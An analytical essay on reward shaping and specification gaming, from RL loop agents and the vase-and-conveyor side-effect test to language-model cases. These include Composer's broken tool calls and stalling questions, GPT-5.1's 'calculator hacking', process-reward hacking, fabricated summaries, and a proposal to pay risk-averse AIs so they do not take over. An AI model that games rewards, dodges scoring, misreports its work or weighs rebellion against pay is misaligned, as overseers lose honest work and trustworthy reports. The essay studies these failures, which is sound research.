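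The second half of the theorem is that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. A different form may leave the best policy unchanged in some environments, but somebody could construct one in which it changes. Parr's slides give the intuition for the case without discounting, where the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero. If the total is positive, the agent may prefer the loop to a task with a small final reward, and if it is negative, the bonus could discourage a patrol robot that is supposed to circle.

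This half matters less when the designer knows the environment. On a one-way track with no side roads, for example, an agent can't collect a progress bonus twice, and every route earns the same amount. The original proof assumed no restrictions on which states can follow which. In 2022, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

Paying each bonus only once stops the circling but doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which route is best. If a milestone worth 25 lies in a dead end, an agent may go there instead of to a finish worth 20. Bonuses for every step are worse, because they can favour long episodes or put off the end. (The section on reward designs compares caps and gated bonuses.)

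### Episodes that end in different places

The proof assumed that the agent runs forever. Most training episodes end, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't disappear. If the agent can influence where the episode ends, it can choose a state with high potential.

Suppose the three-state example also has a ditch next to C. Driving into it ends the episode and gives no reward of its own, but the designer has given it a potential of 25 because it is close to the finish. The agent that drives into the ditch keeps 0.729 × 25, or about 18.2, which is more than the 16.2 it would get for finishing.

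In 2017, Grześ proposed fixing this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. An agent that ends in the ditch then gains nothing in total, because it loses all its accumulated progress reward on entering. The same rule subtracts 10 at the finish.

The remedy protects the best policy but can make training more dangerous. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal. The lava also had a potential of 0, because it ended the episode, so falling in raised the potential as much as reaching the goal would. When the potential was based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava from halfway across earned about 0.5, while the best step towards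 the goal earned about 0.12.

An agent that considered the whole episode would still avoid the lava, since the extra rewards add up to the same total either way and only reaching the goal gives a real reward. Early in training, however, agents respond to the rewards they have just received. During that period, agents with the straight-line potential died in the lava more than twice as often.

### Potentials that change during training

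A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the extra reward for a step from time t to t + 1 is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The sum still telescopes, because the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. If the two amounts differ, they no longer cancel. For example, if an agent gains 5 for reaching B, and the designer then lowers B's potential to 2, the agent should still lose 5 when it leaves. If the program subtracts only 2, the agent keeps 3 without making any progress.

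*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training, using a model that interprets images. It says the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong. Bahrpeyma is more cautious about how the theorem carries over to real systems. Many of them store old steps and learn from them again later, when the designer may have replaced the potential that produced the stored reward. The two numbers that should cancel can then come from different versions of the potential.

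Some bonuses depend on more than the current state. For example, researchers often reward agents for novelty by giving them a bonus when something happens that they failed to predict. Such an agent may stop in front of a screen that shows random images, because it can never predict the next one. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for turning a wide range of bonuses into potential-based ones. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method protects only the first action in an episode, and that later actions may be bad for the original task. Their own method gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training, which removes the incentive to chase it but leaves the agent without its help for part of the training.

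Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to bonuses that depend on an agent's whole history, including many novelty bonuses, and give two methods for converting them. In two small test environments, the converted bonuses kept agents from settling on a bad policy, and some also sped up training. The methods work only if a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later, which rules out most rewards for keeping future options open.

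### What the theorem leaves to training

The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never find, and Wiewiora's result helps explain why. Many learning systems keep a table of estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, which they update as they learn. Wiewiora proved that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on such a system as adding Φ to its initial estimates and giving no bonus. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience later corrects, and it can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good the guess is. Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to systems that use neural networks instead of a table.

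The experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, which did use neural networks, show both effects. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest path around the lava helped agents learn faster than with no bonus. A potential based on straight-line distance, which can lead an agent up to a barrier rather than through the gap, made no clear difference. An ordinary progress bonus did far worse than either, and none of the 20 agents given it learned its task. They calculated that an agent could earn a discounted total of about 2 by shuttling between two neighbouring squares, which is comparable to the total for reaching the goal.

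But some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops in a version with a wall instead of lava, when they could see only a five-by-five patch of the grid. One possible cause was a side effect of the formula. When the potential is negative, an agent earns a small reward even for standing still, because γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is then positive. Over a full episode of 324 steps at the starting distance, these rewards add up to 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized instead. Some agents still got stuck, so the side effect can't be the whole explanation. A potential-based bonus removes the incentive to circle, but a system that sees little of its surroundings may circle anyway.

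### The vase that goes back on the belt

An agent can also reach the intended result, collect the reward and then undo the result. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small test world in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off the belt. It also receives a penalty for disturbing its surroundings, which is meant to prevent unnecessary damage.

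The problem comes from how the penalty defines a disturbance. One natural method compares the world at each step with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase would have broken in that case, so after saving it, the agent keeps being penalized because the vase is whole. It can stop the penalty by putting the vase back where it will break.

Suppose the rescue earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.02 a step and 20 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase in safety ends up with 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, while one that puts it back after one step ends up with about 0.98. When Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with this kind of penalty, the agents put the vase back.

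A 2018 remedy bases the penalty on a comparison between the current world and how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and can't reduce that penalty by reversing it later. To catch delayed damage, the penalty also has to include the predicted effects of each action.

Two years later, several of the same researchers found a problem with this remedy. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The designer wants the agent to shut the door, even though this reverses the agent's own action. The 2018 remedy penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts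 the door, so the agent has no reason to shut it.

The 2020 paper therefore goes back to comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start, and changes the task reward instead. It suggests rewarding the agent for every step at which the vase is intact, rather than for taking it off the belt. With a reward of 1 a step, an agent that put the vase back would avoid a penalty of 0.02 a step but soon lose far more in reward. This seems the better solution, although it requires the designer to specify which results should last.

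### How far a loop resembles a trade

Houlian Chen's paired electricity trades and a progress loop both earn rewards for activity that produces no net change, because the rule counts movement in only one direction or counts both directions as positive. Chen's gain on one trade cancelled his loss on the other, but PJM paid him for the volume of trading. In the three-state example, the agent climbs by 5 twice and drops by 10, and the progress bonus rewards only the climbs. The potential-based bonus also subtracts the drop. PJM could have done something similar by paying refunds only on the volume left after opposite trades cancelled out.

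Unlike Chen, the circling agent gives up a reward it could still collect, the one for finishing. Chen gave up only fees and the chance of a profit on the bet when he cancelled his exposure. A designer can therefore stop the circling by raising the reward for finishing. In the three-state example, finishing becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds about 31.6. Doubling the size of every congestion bet would not have discouraged Chen, because the gains and losses in each pair would have doubled together.

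Raising the final reward is still an unreliable remedy. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, later laps count for much more, and the final reward has to exceed about 332 to keep the agent from circling. A designer who wants a patient agent may therefore need a very large final reward, whereas penalizing the agent for moving back works at any discount factor.

Nobody competes for a progress bonus either. Chen took his refunds from a shared pool, so imitators would have reduced everyone's earnings. A training program can give the same bonus any number of times, and only the discount factor or a time limit keeps the total down.

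FERC's case against Chen also depended on what he knew and what his trades implied to others. Those questions don't arise for the bicycle and the boat, because training strengthened whatever had scored well, and neither system needed any idea of what its designers wanted. Their designers could change the reward formula and train again without having to show that anybody had been deceived. The questions are harder for language models, which can read their instructions.

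The vase agent is more like a trader who buys shares to qualify for a payment, then sells them to stop paying interest on the loan. It rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back to avoid an ongoing penalty. By then it has already received the reward and loses nothing by putting the vase back, so a larger reward for the rescue would make no difference.

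## Language models that avoid the graded result or perform only the rewarded steps

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models can write an answer, ask a question, run a program or stop, and the designer has to decide which of these to reward. Some models have learned to keep their likely failures from being scored, and others have learned to produce only the parts of a task that earn a reward.

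### Broken tool calls and postponed edits

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model Composer partly on the reactions of real users, a process Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, turns those responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

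Composer makes tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. When a call was invalid, Cursor at first dropped the example from the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could bring.

Suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure costs 1. The average payoffs are then:

| Chance of success | Attempt the task | Broken call, dropped | Broken call, counted as a failure |
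|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

If Cursor drops broken calls from the data, the model does better by sending a broken call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the table, an attempt is then the better choice even when it will probably fail.

A dropped example has no reward, so the model learns nothing from it. The effect can still be much the same, because each failure makes the model less likely to attempt that kind of task again. Other responses then become more likely, including a broken call, which training never discourages.

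Composer avoided being scored on tasks it would probably fail, while keeping its full stake in those it could probably do. This is closer to the floor in an executive's collar than to a swap. But a bank that sells a collar takes over the executive's losses, whereas Composer's failures were left out of the training data.

In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The reward could not penalize code that Composer had not written.

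Some of these questions are useful, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. The model has a 90% chance of making a good edit on an easy request and a 40% chance on a hard but clear one. On an ambiguous request, its chance is 40% at first and 90% once the user has explained the request. The last column shows what would happen if each question scored −0.3 instead.

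| Request | Edit now | Ask first, free | Ask first, at a cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hard but clear | −0.2 | 0 (never edits) | −0.3 (never edits) |
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When questions carry no penalty, the model rightly asks about the ambiguous request, but it never attempts the hard one. The user's answer doesn't improve its chances of completing the hard request, so asking another question is still the better option. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive "never reverses", because of a quirk in the reward that they don't describe.

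A penalty of 0.3 would fix all three cases in the table, but not every case. If the chance of a good edit were only 10%, editing would be worth −0.8 and the model would still ask.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, then changed the reward to stabilize that rate, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. They report a comparison for Composer 1.5, in which edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Those figures are for the whole training method, so they don't measure how much either repair helped.

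Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code are less forgiving. This is true only if users' dissatisfaction affects the reward. By discarding the broken calls, Cursor also removed the evidence that Composer had failed.

### Calculator hacking

In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began habitually using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It can mislead users who take the apparent search as a sign that the model checked its answer against a source.

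OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes the behaviour as reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that the model had learned to use search superficially. Neither post identifies the reward responsible. A bonus for using the browser, given regardless of what the model used it for, would produce this behaviour. If a correct answer earned 1 and any use of the browser earned 0.1, a model could collect the extra 0.1 on every question by adding two numbers in the browser, even when a search wouldn't help.

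OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which hints at another explanation. A real search gives the model sources to cite, and a grader may find fault with the citations.

Under the first explanation, the model's reward still depended on its answer but had never depended on whether the search was useful. Under the second, the model avoided having its citations scored. Sheahan and Carroll's description of superficial searching fits the first explanation better, although both could be true.

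Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured across several GPT-5 models. It was much rarer in GPT-5.2 but did not disappear. Williams and colleagues give these rates per 100,000 replies, together with the rates for needless requests for confirmation, which resemble Composer's questions:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
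| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 therefore did it about once in 2,800 replies, three times as often as GPT-5.2. The real change could be smaller or larger, because another model labelled the replies and the sample left out business customers and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations. Rates for many behaviours also varied a good deal from week to week within a single model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, and others less common.

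### Rewards for reasoning steps

Models that solve maths problems usually write out their reasoning before answering. A designer can reward only the final answer, or use a second model, called a process reward model, to score every step of the reasoning. Step scores are a form of shaping reward, and they can speed up learning. In the experiments in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), models that received step scores reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps that answer rewards alone required.

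Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on human judgements of whether each step was correct. They then trained three models from the Qwen family on about 8,000 maths problems. Some runs used only step rewards, some only rewards for correct answers, and some combined step rewards with answer rewards on a tenth of the problems.

They also compared two ways of combining the step scores. The usual method adds them up, while the alternative counts only the worst step. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to a planning step, 1 to a correct solution step and −0.5 to a faulty one:

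| Response | Sum of scores | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Three planning steps, three faulty solution steps | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Three planning steps, three correct solution steps | 6 | 1 |
| Three planning steps, no solution | 3 | 1 |
| Six planning steps, no solution | 6 | 1 |

If the scores are added up, a model that is likely to make mistakes gets a higher total by stopping after the plan. It can also write more planning in place of the solution. Cheng and colleagues observed this pattern and named it "only thinking, not solving". Training collapsed at step 25, even in the run that also had some answer rewards. By step 80, the average score on five maths tests was around 30, down from 39.5 before training.

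Counting only the worst step removes the gain from extra planning. But in the table, a plan with no solution still earns as much as a correct solution, which may be why this method delayed the problem without ending it. One model trained with it on step rewards alone reached an average of 49.3, but at training step 270 its step rewards rose while its rate of correct answers fell sharply. Something similar happened in every run with this method and step rewards alone.

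By then the models were writing "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The scorer gave these empty replies high scores because it rates each step from the text up to that point, so it can't take into account that no solution follows.

A model trained only on step rewards had no answer reward to cancel. Training stayed stable when the model was also rewarded for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems and only the worst step in each solution counted. The resulting model averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 for one trained only on answer rewards.

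Nearly all of that gap comes from one test, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0. Without it, the averages are about 46.0 and 45.3. The mixture also had the best average with the other two Qwen models, and its gain there depended much less on AMC23.

The mixture still failed in one run when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards. Training collapsed at step 365, within five steps of the first sign of trouble. The answer-checking program had begun to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and the model quickly learned to repeat itself.

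*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a scorer trained without human labels. One model eventually learned to write a single step and stop, although hacking began much later than with a scorer trained on human labels. To find out why, the researchers trained a third scorer in the ordinary way, but with labels from the unsupervised scorer instead of humans. The simplest kind of hacking disappeared, which suggests that the human labels contained a pattern the model could exploit.

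A researcher can also look for weaknesses in a scorer without training a model on it. *EST-PRM* (2026) describes a test of five public scorers on 4,687 chains of reasoning, altered in ways that should not have changed their scores. Two scorers reacted mainly to added steps and two to the position of steps. The scorer that was most accurate on ordinary reasoning was not necessarily the hardest to fool. The alterations were simple, and a model in training might find more effective ones.

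Trained models seem to exploit such weaknesses. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote very few, without getting more answers right. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates step rewards as easier to hack than rewards based on verified answers.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to reward steps using another model's judgement, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None gave a useful signal when tested with three sizes of model on two sets of problems. A plausible reward for linear algebra also looked quite different from one for logic, so a designer might have to create a new reward for each kind of task.

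### A code repairer that kept testing

The maths experiments with step rewards alone gave no reward for a correct answer. A small project by two students in 2026 shows that step rewards can outweigh a reward for the final result even when there is one. The students trained a controller to direct a language model that repaired faulty Python programs. At each of up to 20 steps, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or finishing. It earned 1 point if it finished with all the tests passing.

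One version of the controller also earned small rewards for careful work: 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for writing a valid new test and another 0.10 if that test caught an existing bug. The table compares it with a version that had no step rewards but received a small penalty for the computing it used.

| | Charge for computing | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems solved | 78% | 0% |
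| Share of actions that ran tests | 8% | 31% |
| Share of actions that finished the task | 19% | 4% |
| Average steps per problem | 5.2 | 14.5 |

All five training runs with step rewards ended with the controllers solving none of the problems. In four of the runs, the controllers had solved 80% to 90% of the problems early in training, so they had learned to finish repairs before they learned to put them off.

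Finishing ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more step rewards. A test that caught a bug could earn 0.15, so seven such tests would earn slightly more than a successful repair, before small penalties for repetition. The agent could also earn those rewards only while the program still had a bug.

The controller had a stake in the repair but mostly avoided having it scored, like the navigation agents that kept leaving their goal. The students tried paying for only the first test run after each edit, but this did not prevent the collapse because other step rewards remained. (A later section discusses releasing step rewards only if the task succeeds.)

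The project used only 29 unseen problems and a very small controller, and the language model itself did not learn. This simple setup makes the incentive easy to see, but a large model trained directly on the same rewards might behave differently.

### Rewards for consistent answers

A designer who doesn't have the correct answers can ask a model the same question several times and reward the most common answer, hoping that it is usually right.

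*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this failure in a small Qwen model trained on science questions. After 846 training steps, the model answered 0 to a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in water and to another about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning contained both correct answers, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed, but the model replaced them with 0 at the end. It received the full reward because all of its attempts agreed.

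The reward depends only on whether a model's answers agree with each other, not on whether they are correct. If 60% of a model's honest attempts at a question give the same answer, its average reward is 0.6, while a model that always answers 0 earns 1.

### Rewards for declining to answer

A model that is likely to be wrong may do better to decline, and a designer can give it a reason to. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs w and declining earns d. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays more than declining when

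p − (1 − p)w > d

which is the same as

p > (d + w)/(1 + w)

If wrong answers aren't penalized and declining earns nothing, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why some models guess an answer to a science problem and then check that it fits, instead of deriving it. The paper proposes penalizing bad reasoning as well as bad answers. But that would require a judge of the reasoning, and the maths experiments show how a model can learn to exploit one.

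If a wrong answer scores −1 and declining scores 0, the threshold is 50%. Composer had the same choice in the first table, because it could unofficially decline by making a broken tool call.

Rewarding the model for declining raises the threshold further. With d at 0.3, the model should answer only if it is at least 65% sure. The reward is a bonus that the model gets whatever the correct answer is. If it is too generous, the model may decline problems it could have learned to solve. A model that is right 60% of the time and can't tell easy problems from hard ones would average 0.2 by answering and 0.3 by declining. It would decline everything and have no successes to learn from.

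Giving a model permission to decline reduces specification gaming even without a payment, but does not eliminate it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, asked models to write programs that had to pass a set of tests. One test expected a wrong result, so only a program that produced that result could pass them all. The models could enter a command to give up without submitting anything, which substantially reduced gaming on such tasks, but some still wrote programs to satisfy the faulty test. Even with this option, the version with easy programming problems was among the three settings with the most gaming, out of eight.

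These models were not being trained during the test, so they had no reward to lose by giving up. Earlier training may have made them more likely to pursue a high score anyway. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the model that had received additional reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the other.

In another of their settings, models could avoid being scored. A customer service model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it left the link out for an angry customer than for a friendly one. The incentive is a higher average rating. If eight friendly customers would give five stars and two angry ones would give one, the average is 4.2 when everyone gets the link and 5 when the angry customers don't.

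In a third setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model read the program that would check its work, which tested only whether it had submitted every answer in the right format, not whether the answers were accurate. It then invented a summary of an article that wasn't there. Reporting the empty file would have been more useful to whoever had set the task.

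### Answers that cover several possibilities

A model can also hedge within a single answer. Suppose it has to explain why a machine failed, and one explanation has a 40% chance of being right, another 30% and a third 20%. If the grader gives full marks whenever the right explanation appears somewhere in the answer, the model scores 0.4 on average for naming only the most likely one and 0.9 for naming all three.

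Naming all three explanations is the closest a language model comes to Houlian Chen's opposite trades. The model then has little to gain from choosing the right one, and the user still doesn't know which part to replace. A grader can prevent this by accepting only one final answer. The test in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* does something similar by having the model put its final answer between two markers.

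The evidence about length is better than the evidence about contradictory answers. HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and scored 64.2, the highest of the five models OpenAI compared. After OpenAI deducted about 3 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, GPT-5.1's score fell to 50.9, the lowest of the five.

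Some of the extra text may have been useful to patients or doctors, but the deduction is the same whether or not it was. It is also unclear from the scores whether GPT-5.1 listed alternatives to be safe or had learned to write at length for some other reason.

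## Paying an AI system a safe sum plus a bonus for good results

Some researchers want to pay AI systems in money or computing time, in case training leaves a system with goals its developer didn't intend. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying such a system a modest sum for cooperating, so that it has something to lose if it tries to seize power. For work that nobody can judge yet, the developer would add a bonus later if the work proves good. The bonus gives the system a reason to do the work well, but it may be too small a part of the total payment to influence the system's choices.

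### Valuing extra money less and less

If an AI system values every extra dollar equally and sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its developer would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought therefore wants developers to train systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Its main example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

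where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Utility is 0 at $0 and never reaches 1. A sum of $100 brings 0.632 and $500 brings 0.993, so the rest of the universe can add only 0.007.

Forethought's calculation assumes that the system sees only a 51% chance that its developer will make a promised payment of x dollars. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × u(x), while a rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. The system cooperates if u(x) is above 0.5/0.51, or about 0.980, which requires a payment of about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is the present value of a wage of about 10 cents a day.

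With this function, a system's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money it already has. After earning $1 million, it still values the next $400 as much as any larger sum. The 0.01 sets how cautious the system is. A much more cautious system would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. A system with 0.000001 in place of 0.01 would need about $3.94 million to cooperate, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for very capable systems.

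A developer could train this caution by having a model choose between gambles with stated odds and rewarding it for picking the one with the highest expected utility. The right answer is easy to calculate, but the prizes have to be small if the developer is really going to pay them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on low-stakes gambles to test whether its caution would carry over to enormous stakes. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, Elliott Thornley, who worked on both papers, described results from models of about this size as "good but far from perfect". Another participant doubted that the caution would carry over in a badly misaligned system, which is where it would be needed.

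### How a safe $500 crowds out the bonus

The bonus is meant for work such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned system could hand in a plan that looks sound but would let a more powerful AI take over. A developer that can't recognize a bad plan can't pay less for it. Forethought's suggested remedies include audits, having a second AI criticize the work, and promising to pay later, once people can judge the plan. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633.

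Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, objected that a risk-averse system would tell people what they want to hear. In his example, the system can rebel with a 50% chance of success, write a pleasing plan that people will accept but will fail, or write an honest plan that people may reject. If people pay only for plans they accept, the honest plan is worse for the system than rebellion unless people are more than 50% likely to accept it. The pleasing plan is certain to earn the payment, even though it leads to disaster.

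Thornley replied that Byrnes had assumed the wrong payment rule. The developer should pay the $500 whether or not it accepts the plan, as long as the system follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. The developer should pay the bonus only if humanity survives and later approves of the work. Both plans then earn the system $500, but only the honest one offers a good chance of the bonus.

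Byrnes answered that the system would still care very little about whether its plan worked. If it saw even a small chance that people would mistake a good plan for sabotage and withhold the $500, it would write a more pleasing plan instead. Thornley agreed, noting that $500 already gives the system 99.3% of the utility it could ever have. A bonus can add at most the remaining 0.7%, so the system will avoid any plan that puts the $500 at that much risk.

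That limit applies when honest advice is certain to earn the bonus. Let u be the utility of the safe payment, q the chance that honest advice earns a very large bonus, and r the risk that it costs the system both payments. If a pleasing plan never earns the bonus, honesty is the better choice when

(1 − r)[u + q(1 − u)] > u

The last two columns of the table give the highest r at which the system would still be honest.

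| Safe payment | Share of maximum utility | Most a bonus can add | Risk accepted if the bonus is certain | Risk accepted if the bonus has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| $230 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| $100 | 63% | 37% | 37% | 5.5% |

A system with a safe $500 won't propose an honest plan that carries a 1% risk of a false alarm, however large the bonus. If the safe sum were $100, a 2% chance of a large bonus would be enough to make the system propose the plan.

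### Thornley's remedies

Thornley's main remedy is to make the safe payment almost unconditional and to convince the system of this. If neither plan puts the $500 at risk, the system will choose the plan that gains it more from the bonus, even if the difference is tiny. But the payment can't be wholly unconditional, because a system that would be paid even after rebelling has nothing to lose by rebelling. The developer has to withhold payment for suspicious behaviour but still pay for plans that look suspicious. That may be hard to promise convincingly, since a plan with a hidden flaw is among the things the developer most fears.

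The developer could also lower the safe payment, but the system would then need more trust that it will be paid. Thornley points out that the system would still prefer $100 to a 63% chance of a successful rebellion, but this assumes it is sure of getting the $100. If it sees only an 80% chance of getting the money, the offer is worth about as much to it as a 50.6% chance of a successful rebellion, which is barely better than a rebellion with a 50% chance of success.

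This remedy is more limited for more capable systems. If a system estimates its chance of taking over at 90%, the safe payment must give it at least 90% of its maximum utility, which leaves at most 10% for the bonus. Training the system to be less cautious wouldn't help, because the required payment would rise in proportion and still provide the same share of its maximum utility.

Byrnes also worried that a system wouldn't think very hard if it had to pay for its own computing time. The formula supports this. If the system has no chance of the bonus without further thought, paying $10 for that thought is worthwhile only if it raises the chance above 9.5%, and paying $100 only if it raises the chance above 63%. These thresholds are the same whether the safe payment is $500 or $100, so lowering the payment doesn't solve the problem. Thornley would give the system free computing time up to a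 generous limit.

A system may also have no good plan to offer. Refusing to pay the system for admitting this would encourage it to make something up. Thornley would treat "I don't know of any adequate plan" like any other plan, paying $500 now and the bonus if humanity survives. The system would then give this answer if it thought doing so gave humanity the best chance, as long as it trusted that the $500 was safe.

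The $500 is of little use to a system that expects a disaster before it can spend the money. Byrnes thought the proposal therefore needed systems that care much more about the near future. Thornley replied that they only need a good enough chance to "bank" the money, that is, use it in a way that a later disaster can't undo. For example, a system that wants paperclips to have existed could make some straight away.

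In Thornley's example, honest advice has only a 1% chance of preventing disaster, while rebellion has a 50% chance of leaving the system with nothing. Honest advice is still better for the system if it has at least a 49.5% chance of banking its pay, because the chance of ending up with nothing is then no more than about 50%. This works only for goals that money can advance before the disaster. Thornley thinks almost all goals qualify, since even a system that wants paperclips in the year 3000 could try launching some into space.

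These remedies affect what the system tries to do, but Thornley concedes that the system might still do it badly. It could sincerely try to write a plan for controlling a much more powerful AI and make a mistake that causes the plan to fail.

### Could the system insure its bonus?

A risk-neutral system gains nothing by making its payoff less variable, but training it to be risk-averse would give it the same motive to hedge that executives have. This is an inference from Forethought's utility function rather than from observed behavior.

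Take a system with a 50% chance of earning a $400 bonus if it works honestly. The bonus is worth $200 on average, but the system would accept any certain payment above

−100 × ln(0.5 + 0.5e^(−4)) ≈ $67.50

A 50% chance of a bonus, however large, is worth at most about $69 to the AI system. A risk-neutral buyer who expects honest work would pay up to $200 for the bonus, so both sides could gain from a sale. Once the system has sold the whole bonus, its pay no longer depends on whether its plan is good.

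A buyer who expects careless work after the sale would offer less. If careless work has a 10% chance of earning the bonus, such a buyer would pay at most $40, and the system would refuse. But if the chance is above about 17%, the buyer can still offer more than $67.50.

Forethought expects risk-averse systems to avoid risky investments, which would make it hard for them to build up enough wealth to take over. Risk aversion would also make insurance against missing the bonus attractive, because it would reduce the system's total risk. To buy it, the system would need a trading partner and some way to make an agreement. Developers could block the trade when they vet the system's spending. However, Forethought also suggests letting AI systems own property and sign contracts as one way to make promises of payment credible, and this would make hedging easier.

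Copies of a system could also insure each other. If a hundred copies do separate work and agree to share their $400 bonuses equally, each copy's success raises its own pay by only $4. This would weaken the incentives of copies that care only about their own money. Forethought considers the possibility that copies care as much about each other's money as about their own, in which case they would not need to pool it.

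A bonus that depends on humanity's survival is much harder to insure. The insurer would have to pay after a disaster that had probably destroyed the insurer, the courts and anything the money could buy. Pooling bonuses among copies of the system doesn't help either, since every copy would lose its bonus in the same disaster. But Thornley's bonus also depends on people approving of the work, and the system could insure against their disapproval, since an insurer could still pay if humanity survived.

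The system could also sell the bonus in advance. The buyer would pay today and collect later if humanity survived, much as a bank pays an executive upfront under a prepaid forward. The buyer might not ask for much of a discount for the risk of extinction, because an ordinary bond wouldn't repay anybody after extinction either. To preserve the incentive, the developer would have to prevent the system from selling the bonus as well as insuring it. The system might still want humanity to survive for other reasons, for example if the same disaster would destroy something it values, but that motive wouldn't come from the bonus.

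### Compensating an agent for being shut down

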